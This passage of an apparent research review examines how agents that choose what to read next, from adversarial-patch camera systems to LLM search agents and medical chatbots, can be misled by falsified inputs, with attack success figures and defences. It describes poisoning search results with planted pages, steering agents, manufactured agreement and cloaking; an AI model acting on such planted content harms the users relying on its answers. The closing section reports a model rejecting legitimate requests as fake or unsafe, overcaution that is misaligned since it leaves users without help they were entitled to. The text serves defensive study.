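A policy that always reads the same feature first gets no guarantee if an attacker can alter that feature, because the feature's πᵢ is 1. Such policies are common. An agent knows nothing that distinguishes one case from another before its first reading, so a greedy agent without randomness always starts with the same feature. Only features the attacker can alter count towards the bound, so a clinic's agent could read laboratory results in a predictable order and randomize only its choice among questions the patient can answer falsely.

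Before using the agent, an operator could estimate its probabilities of reading different features by running it, say, 1,000 times on each complete record in a test set and counting how often it reads each feature. The operator could then use these frequencies to put an upper bound on the average loss of accuracy from an attack on similar cases. A certificate for one patient would still require many runs on that patient, and therefore many more readings.

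The bound can also be far too pessimistic. The random-order scanner runs two tests on a file that all five tests would flag. If the attacker falsifies two of the five results, the scanner has a 70 percent chance of seeing at least one of them, but the attack succeeds only 10 percent of the time because one false clearance usually just makes the scanner run more tests.

The guarantee doesn't hold against an online attacker, because the argument requires S to be fixed before the agent tosses its coins. Suppose an agent tosses one coin to choose between two equally informative groups of features, then reads the chosen group in a fixed order. A static attacker who alters one feature can affect at most half the runs, but an online attacker can see from the first query which group the agent chose and falsify the next feature in every run.

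### Requiring the verdict to survive false readings

The scanner's first two clearances are convincing only if both are genuine. If one is false, the genuine results would have been one flag and one clearance, which leave the odds even. A stricter rule would let the scanner stop only if it would still be 90 percent confident if any m of the results it has read were reversed.

Reversing one result changes the difference between flags and clearances by two. Since the scanner normally needs a lead of two, it needs a lead of 2 + 2m under the stricter rule. For m = 1, the first four results must match for the scanner to stop early. If they don't, it runs the fifth test and takes the majority. An attacker then needs three false results, instead of two, to clear a file that all five tests would flag.

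The stricter confidence rule raises the average number of tests from 2.74 to 4.59. The exact rule, which stops once no remaining result could change the majority, gives the same verdicts with an average of 3.63. This makes the stricter confidence rule a poor choice for a scanner with five tests. It becomes useful when there are so many features that reading enough of them to be certain of the majority would take far too long.

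The next table shows this for a scanner with 101 equally good tests, run in a fixed order that the attacker knows. The last column applies to a malicious file that every test would flag.

| The scanner stops when | Tests read, on average | Accuracy without attack | False results the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict leads by 2 | 2.9 | 94.1% | 2 |
| One verdict leads by 4 (m = 1) | 6.6 | 99.6% | 4 |
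| One verdict leads by 6 (m = 2) | 10.0 | 99.98% | 6 |
| The majority is settled | 64 | Nearly 100% | 51 |

The scanner needs about 3.5 more tests for each additional false reading that the rule tolerates. These tests also improve accuracy on files that haven't been tampered with. But the rule guarantees only that the genuine results among those the scanner has read support its verdict. That verdict may differ from the one a classifier would reach with every test result, so an attacker can still hide a payload from the tests that the scanner skips.

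The same check works with other predictors. An agent with eight yes/no answers can test its prediction against any single false answer by reversing each one in turn, which takes eight extra predictions without reading more features. Checking every pair of false answers takes another 28 predictions. The agent reads more features only if one of these reversals would change its prediction or leave it too uncertain.

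Allowing for one false reading can also catch steering. In the earlier example, an attacker marks a malicious program as a document, so the scanner runs two document tests, which clear it. A scanner that allowed for one false reading would also check its verdict for the case where the header is wrong. With no program test results, it would have little reason to call a program clean, so it would have to run some program tests. This depends on the predictor handling unusual combinations of features sensibly. A network trained only on ordinary cases may have had no examples of programs with only document test results, and could be confident without good reason.

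### Moving a camera to get a better view

Experiments with moving cameras provide the best evidence that choosing what to read next can help a defender. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial patches, printed patterns that make a vision system misidentify whatever carries them. In their main experiment, the patch was a pair of glasses meant to fool face recognition. The attacker wanted either to pass for a specific other person (impersonation) or to avoid a match with their own photograph (dodging).

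The defender has two networks. A perception network combines the current view with what it kept from earlier views and updates its answer. A policy network then turns the camera, up to about 20 degrees sideways and 14 degrees up or down. The system takes four views of each face.

Wu and colleagues first trained the perception network on random views, and then trained both networks together. Their simulator let them calculate how each camera movement affected the error. Some of the training faces wore patches of random noise, but none wore a patch produced by an attack. The researchers also prove that, under one training objective and with unlimited data and network capacity, the best policy always picks the view that most reduces uncertainty about the label. This is the greedy rule of AFA without a penalty for each reading.

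The attacks were tested on 100 pairs of faces, with patches covering 8 percent of the image. The table shows how often impersonation succeeded as parts of the defence were added.

| System | Patch not designed for a changing viewpoint | Patch designed for many viewpoints | Patch designed for this defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recogniser, one view | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Ordinary recogniser, random views | 4.2% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
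| Trained perception network, random views | 18.1% | 30.8% | 31.1% |
| The same, with a learned camera policy | 3.1% | 11.3% | 15.6% |
| The same, also trained on noise patches | 4.1% | 7.2% | 8.3% |

Random movement defeated a patch that worked from only one angle, but it did little against a patch designed to work from many angles. Learning where to look cut the success rate of the strongest attack by about half, from 31 to 16 percent. This comparison is the most relevant to AFA because it shows that an adaptive policy can make a system harder to fool than random reading does. The defended system was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered faces (90.5 percent versus 88.9 percent).

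Dodging worked better, succeeding 22 percent of the time against the full defence when the attacker took the camera's movements into account. It succeeded at least 65 percent of the time against the other defences in the comparison.

These figures probably understate what an attacker could achieve. The most successful dodging attack modelled the camera as moving at random. Another attack used the gradient through all four steps of the real policy, but succeeded only 16 percent of the time. An attacker with better information should do at least as well, so the optimisation must have missed patches that work. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gradient vanished or exploded over the sequence of steps. As with the glimpse models described earlier, the failure of a gradient attack is weak evidence that the system is robust.

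### A camera that plans ahead

The first system's greedy policy tended to return to viewpoints it had already tried. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, by largely the same team, uses reinforcement learning to plan over up to 16 views. After each view, the policy's reward depends on how much the prediction error has fallen. The researchers also replaced the noise patches with patches computed in advance to fool the underlying vision network.

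On faces, the strongest attack tested succeeded 7.4 percent of the time at impersonation and 14.4 percent at dodging, compared with 9.4 and 22.1 percent against the first system. Accuracy on unaltered faces fell slightly, from 90.5 to 89.0 percent.

A harder test used scanned three-dimensional objects. Attacks that ignored the defence succeeded at most 4.3 percent of the time, but one that took it into account succeeded 29 percent of the time. Attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time against the next-best defence and 100 percent of the time against an undefended classifier. Planning ahead helped, but testing only with attacks that ignored the defence would have understated the attack success rate by a factor of about seven.

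The team also tested the system on vehicle detection in a driving simulator, with patches covering a quarter of each vehicle as seen from the front. The patches reduced an undefended detector's average precision, which accounts for both missed vehicles and false detections, from 81 percent to between 28 and 39 percent. The moving system's average precision stayed between 82 and 83 percent.

### What if the attacker controls every view?

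A camera could defeat a patch by turning until the patch is out of sight. The face experiments limited the camera's angles to prevent this, so the improvement there must have come from combining views in which the patch was still visible. For the scanned objects, the camera could move 90 degrees to either side, so some views may have shown very little of the patch.

In all these tests, most of the face or object remained genuine. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) describes attacks that go further, including patterned clothing that works from many angles and camouflage that covers a vehicle's entire surface. If an attacker could make one person look exactly like another from every angle, the camera would receive the same images in both cases, and no policy could tell the two people apart.

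The defence therefore depends on how much untampered evidence remains. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the defence can weaken quickly as the attacker controls more of the image. When they enlarged the patch from 8 to 12 percent of the image, the success rate of dodging attacks using a patch designed for many viewpoints rose from 14 to 35 percent.

An AFA agent may have a harder task than the camera. A new angle distorts the patch and also shows more of the real face, but rereading a false answer reveals nothing new. The closest equivalent would be to read a related feature from a source the patient doesn't control, such as a pharmacy record to check what they say about their medication. Like the camera, an agent could do this routinely, without waiting for an anomaly detector's alarm. Each check would take time or money, though, and the camera experiments did not penalize extra views.

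### Planning for sensors that may fail

Some attackers can disable a source of information without being able to falsify it. Schlotfeldt, Tzoumas and colleagues (2018), in *Resilient Active Information Gathering with Mobile Robots*, studied teams of robots that track moving targets while an attacker jams some of their sensors. Each robot chooses where to go, and therefore what it can measure. The aim is to choose movements that still gather as much information as possible after the worst loss of up to r robots:

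max over plans u, min over sets A of at most r robots, J(u without A)

J measures the information the remaining robots collect. Finding the worst set to remove is too slow in general, so the algorithm guesses it:

1. Each robot plans a route as if it were alone, and calculates how much information it would gather.
2. The r robots with the highest values become the "bait", and keep the routes they planned alone.
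3. The other robots plan together as if the bait robots didn't exist.

The other robots have already planned for losing the bait robots, which are the team's most informative members. If the attacker removes different robots instead, the team still has the bait robots.

An invented example shows how this would work for features. A hospital can order three of four tests together, and one of the three may fail. Test A provides 10 units of information. Test B provides 8, but adds nothing if A is available. Tests C and D provide 4 and 3 units that don't overlap with anything else. Ordinary planning picks A, C and D, worth 17 units, but only 7 remain if A fails. The resilient algorithm selects A as bait, then adds B and C, the best pair without it. These three tests are worth 14 units, 3 fewer than the ordinary plan, but at least 10 remain whichever one fails, 3 more than in the ordinary plan's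 worst case.

The algorithm has a guarantee if J has diminishing returns, meaning that a robot adds no more information to a larger team than to a smaller one. If the robots solve their separate planning problems perfectly, the algorithm achieves at least a fraction

max(1 − κ, 1/(1 + r))

of the best possible worst-case value. The curvature, κ, measures overlap. It is 0 if every robot contributes the same amount whatever the others do, and 1 if some robot adds nothing once the others are present. With two possible losses, the guarantee is at least one third. It falls by half when the robots use a practical method to plan together.

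Schlotfeldt and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary planning in simulations. The table gives the error in the targets' estimated positions, in metres.

| Robots | Targets | Robots attacked | Mean error, ordinary | Mean error, resilient | Peak error, ordinary | Peak error, resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 57.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
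| 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 4.39 | 1.20 | 69.8 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 10.67 | 4.90 | 225.5 | 103.8 |

The peak errors are reported as 2 to 30 times better, but in one of these settings the improvement was only about 6 percent. The benefit was generally largest when the attacker disabled most of the team.

In a test with two real drones and two stationary targets, each drone stayed near its closest target under ordinary planning, so jamming one drone left a target unwatched. Under resilient planning, both drones moved back and forth between the targets. This gave each drone information about both, but neither could watch one target continuously.

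In *Resilient Active Information Acquisition with Teams of Robots*, Schlotfeldt, Tzoumas and Pappas (2021) added regular replanning. Their system, RAIN, observes which robots are under attack, updates its estimates and plans again. The guarantee covers each round of planning but not the whole task. In a simulated surveillance task, RAIN did about 24 percent better than ordinary planning on the average time between visits to the same building, even when both methods replanned at every step. The simulated attacks were approximately the worst possible, since finding the exact worst case would have taken too long.

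The 2021 paper notes that planning for the worst case would be unnecessary if the robots could observe an attack and replan instantly. An AFA agent that reads one feature at a time can almost do this, because it learns of a refusal before choosing the next feature. It therefore needs resilient planning less than a hospital that orders several tests together. But replanning can't replace a feature that has no substitute, so an agent facing an online attacker still has to consider which features might disappear before it reads them.

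Related theory addresses feature selection more directly. *Resilient Monotone Submodular Function Maximization* (2017) studies how to choose a set of items when an attacker may then remove some of them, and mentions feature selection for machine learning as an application. *Resilient Monotone Sequential Maximization* (2018) extends this to a series of choices, each of which takes earlier removals into account. Its guarantee is the closest of these to active feature acquisition, though it also covers only removed items, not false ones.

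The assumption of diminishing returns often fails in AFA. The indicator in the example by Norcliffe and colleagues is worthless alone but decisive together with the feature it names, so its value rises as the agent reads more. The bait algorithm ranks items by what they contribute alone, so it would put the indicator last, although an attacker would want to remove it first. A weaker guarantee covers cases without diminishing returns, but it falls to zero in this example. Protecting the agent would require a second indicator that the attacker can't remove along with the first.

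## Do language-model agents that search for information face the same problem?

Search agents face the same problem, and researchers have attacked them far more often than other AFA agents. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, a single false page often changed an agent's answer even though the agent could have found the truth by reading further. Reading more usually helped, but some agents became easier to mislead when several planted pages agreed.

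### How far the comparison holds

A search agent is a language model that queries a search engine, reads some of the results and stops when it judges that it can answer. The pages it hasn't opened are its unread features, and anyone who can publish a page may control some of them. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, describes the process in almost the same terms used for AFA. The state is the question plus everything the agent has retrieved. A policy uses the state to choose another query or to stop, and a separate rule turns the final state into an answer.

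Some medical dialogue systems are even closer to AFA. The simulated clinician in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) asks whichever question should most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, which is the greedy AFA rule. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes two other systems, BED-LLM and MedClarify, that choose questions the same way.

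Web search differs from AFA in several ways. The web has no fixed list of features, so an attacker can add pages as well as alter existing ones. Nobody can read the whole web, so there is usually no full-information classifier to compare the agent with. A page can also contain hidden instructions to the agent, an attack called prompt injection, which has no counterpart in AFA. The experiments below mostly concern false information.

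### What one false page can do

In a typical DRNoise task, an agent must find which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No page states the answer, but the agent can work it out from either of two sets of business records. A second version of each task adds one ordinary-looking page that states a wrong answer.

Over 100 tasks, that page cut the accuracy of the four strongest models by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 82 to 16 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 96 to 26, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 89 to 1. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports a similarly large drop in six leading models after one plausible false article appeared at the top of the search results, and the agents searched barely more than usual.

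In DRNoise, the false page changed the search as well as the answer. GPT-5.4 made 7.1 searches per task without the page and 4.5 with it. It always retrieved at least one true record, but it retrieved a complete set in only 16 percent of tasks, down from 45 percent. This resembles the scanner that stops after two false clearances. Early stopping does not fully explain the false answers, though, because in two of three search histories that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it.

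Another test comes close to the full-information comparison that the medical questionnaire experiment lacked. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the relevant records at once, it solved all 100 tasks without the false page and 91 with it. When it had to search, it solved 81 without the false page and 12 with it. Searching therefore led it to solve 19 fewer tasks without an attacker and 79 fewer with one. Some of this gap is not due to partial observation, because in the test without searching, the researchers had already separated the relevant records from a large collection of unrelated pages.

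A larger search budget may not help an agent that stops too soon. Suppose an agent has read the false page and needs m more searches to refute it. Before each search, it stops with probability s and repeats the false claim. It reaches the refutation with probability (1 − s)^m, and allowing it more than m searches doesn't change this. With s = 0.2 and m = 3, the probability is 0.512, so the agent gives the false answer about 49 percent of the time.

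Planted material can also make agents search for longer. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a compromised search tool that returned the same article, about Pavia Cathedral, for nearly every query. The agents searched for about one extra round, but their answer scores still fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points. The article was presumably irrelevant to most of the questions, so it left the agents uncertain, whereas the false page in DRNoise offered them an answer. Similarly, some attacks on multi-exit networks delayed a decision, while others hastened a wrong one.

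Some evidence suggests that attackers can also steer these agents. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used linked documents to draw agents away from the user's question, and obtained the attacker's intended response 23 to 78 percent of the time. The documents contained instructions as well as false claims, and the agents used open models from 2024 and 2025.

An older attack, PoisonedRAG, did much worse against these agents, succeeding at most 10 percent of the time. *TRIS* (2026) reports that PoisonedRAG succeeds more than 90 percent of the time against systems that search only once, when five passages are planted per question. This suggests that repeated searching helps protect against the attack, but the comparison is uneven because Choi and colleagues were trying to elicit a harmful response, which a model may refuse to give for other reasons.

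### Does opening more sources help?

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by running 17 models on 300 cases built to cover misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful output and prompt injection. Each case added one unreliable page to the results of the agent's first search, and later searches returned only genuine results. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model.

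| Who decides when to stop | Up to 3 searches | Up to 6 searches | Up to 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| The researchers, who make it use every search | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |

Raising the search limit did not protect an agent that could stop early, but making the agent use all its searches halved the attack's success rate. The test favours further reading because the attacker controlled only one page. The success rates are also higher than a typical unreliable page would achieve, since the researchers kept only cases that had already fooled a small model. In a similar set-up, the safest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was misled 4.6 percent of the time.

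Agents that write long research reports also did better when they kept reading after finding the false claim. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested six combinations of software and model. No report endorsed the chosen false conclusions until the researchers planted a document supporting them, and then an average of 54.7 percent did. In a separate test of timing, the rate was 40.5 percent when the document arrived before the research began, 44.2 percent when it arrived partway through, and 85.5 percent when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. The earlier documents did less harm, perhaps because these systems follow a research plan and don't stop at the first plausible answer.

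The number of searches a model makes is a poor guide to its robustness. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tried to make 13 models recommend products and services of the attacker's choice. The attacks succeeded 9.1 percent of the time against DeepSeek V4 Pro, which averaged 4.9 searches, and 0.8 percent of the time against GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 1.4. The GPT models' low search rates suggest that they rely more on what they learned in training. The attacks never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they succeeded most often against Gemini 3 Flash, at 31.4 percent.

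More sources can help the attacker. When planted pages seemed to come from different kinds of source, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the product 39 percent of the time with one page, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Repeating a single source made little difference. Zhu and colleagues found no such steady rise in their six combinations, where the rate was 61 percent with three documents and 58 percent with five. But in Google's Gemini Deep Research, the rate doubled from 27 percent with one document to 54 percent with three.

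Manufactured agreement has already worked outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

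### Patients who mislead a medical chatbot

Dialogue with a patient resembles the adaptive questionnaire more than web search does, because one person supplies all the answers and hears each question before answering. In *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026), five language models interviewed patients simulated by another model and could ask up to 20 questions. The full experiment had 7,225 dialogues on 85 cases. The table gives diagnostic accuracy for four kinds of patient.

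| Model | Questions asked of a cooperative patient | Cooperative | Withholds facts | Invents symptoms | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 54.1% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 82.4% | 74.1% | 63.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 12.3 | 69.4% | 63.5% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9 | 90.6% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4 | 77.6% | 68.2% | 55.3% | 29.4% |

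Invented symptoms did roughly twice as much damage as withheld facts, although the models still learned most of the true facts. Combining the two did more damage than expected from their separate effects. In one case, the patient had a harmless inner-ear disorder that causes brief dizziness when the head moves. All five models diagnosed it when the patient only withheld facts or only invented symptoms. When the patient did both, holding back the facts that would have contradicted the false story, four models diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a kind of small stroke.

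Luo, Jiang and Wu conclude that asking more questions recovers withheld facts but can't make up for false ones. Their accuracy figures don't clearly support this contrast, because the two models that asked the most questions lost no more accuracy to invented symptoms than the other three did. The models also differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't make any of them ask more questions, whereas Dong and colleagues did make their models search more. The proposed remedy, checking a patient's account against examinations, laboratory results or health records, is sensible whether or not the contrast holds, but the experiment didn't test it.

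The results mostly concern the diagnosis, so they give only a hint about steering. One patient with a dangerous reaction to a drug invented symptoms of meningitis. Claude asked about medication and found the cause, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini never asked and got the diagnosis wrong. The invented symptoms steered those two models only if they would have asked an honest patient about medication. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that older models, including GPT-4o, more often fixed on an early diagnosis and asked too few questions when patients described their symptoms vaguely or misleadingly.

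### Pages that change for automated visitors

A website can detect an automated visitor and show it different content from what people see, a practice called cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) warned that cloaking could create a parallel web of poisoned pages visible only to AI agents.

So far, sites refuse agents much more often than they deceive them. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from thousands of popular sites in October 2026, once as an ordinary browser and again under the names of various AI agents. About 21 percent of sites refused a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User, and about 5 percent showed it a different page. Much of the difference in content was not aimed at AI, since 2.9 percent of sites also changed their pages for an unknown bot. Only four sites showed agents text that was written for AI systems and not shown to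 browsers. One of these, a major news publisher, gave agents a bank's sponsored copy.

When a site refuses an agent's request, it withholds features from the agent. An agent that answered from a refusal notice instead of the real page nearly always gave a materially different answer. But many of the sites were refusing visitors who could not prove their identity. Anthropic's page-fetching service, which sites can verify by its network address, received 77 percent of the tested pages that sites had refused to an unverified visitor using the same name.

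These sites adapt only to who is asking, while the online attacker in the theory also adapts to what the agent has already read. An agent can look for cloaking by fetching each page again as a browser and flagging any text that appears only in the copy served to the agent. Pages also change between visits for reasons unrelated to cloaking, so a simple comparison wrongly flagged 7.2 percent of sites. Using repeated browser visits to estimate this normal variation reduced false alarms to 0.9 percent. The comparison can't detect a false page that everyone sees. Of 77 sites whose pages contained suspicious text aimed at AI systems, 76 showed the same text to browsers.

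### How well do defences work?

The simplest defence is to warn the agent about unreliable sources. Bi and colleagues tested this on ten models, using 120 shopping queries and planted pages for fictional brands. The pages presented a claim on its own, in a guide or review, or backed by fake ratings and certificates. The table shows how often three of the newest models recommended a fictional brand after coming across it.

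| Model | Prompt | Bare claim | Guide or review | Fake supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Ordinary | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | With warning | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Ordinary | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | With warning | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | Ordinary | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | With warning | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |

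With the warning, agents checked the brand against an independent page in about 17 percent of runs across all ten models, up from about 2 percent. Agents that had already accepted a brand usually dropped it after such a check (in 17 of 23 runs with the warning), so the main problem was that they rarely checked. The warning also added an average of 1.8 searches or page visits per query and made every model's answers slightly less useful.

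More specific instructions can work much better, but only if whoever writes them knows what kind of attack to expect. In DRNoise, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score on the tasks with a false page from 12 to 28 out of 100. Telling the model to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, which addresses the weakness of this particular attack, raised the score to between 64 and 67.

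Another option is to check sources separately. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini screen search results before the agent received them. The screening caught only 44 percent of the unreliable pages but cut the attack's success by about half. A reminder in the prompt had little effect. A model that can identify a false document when asked to check it may still trust the document in the middle of a longer task. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, all three models behind the agents had judged every planted document misleading beforehand.

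Zhu and colleagues also tested two ways of requiring confirmation: a prompt that told the agent to support important claims with primary sources or independent evidence, and a second agent that rechecked the finished report claim by claim. Without either defence, one of the two research systems endorsed the false conclusion in 60 to 76 percent of reports, depending on the model. The prompt reduced this to 37 to 57 percent, and the recheck to 20 to 58 percent. Using both worked best for two models, but for the third it left the rate at 62 percent, higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the planted document again and take it as confirmation.

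An agent can also become too suspicious. Chen, Ren and colleagues asked models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the fabricated add-on in all ten attacked cases. But in the ten cases without an attack, it never gave a useful answer, and in eight it dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered well in all ten cases without an attack but recommended the fabricated add-on in every attacked case.
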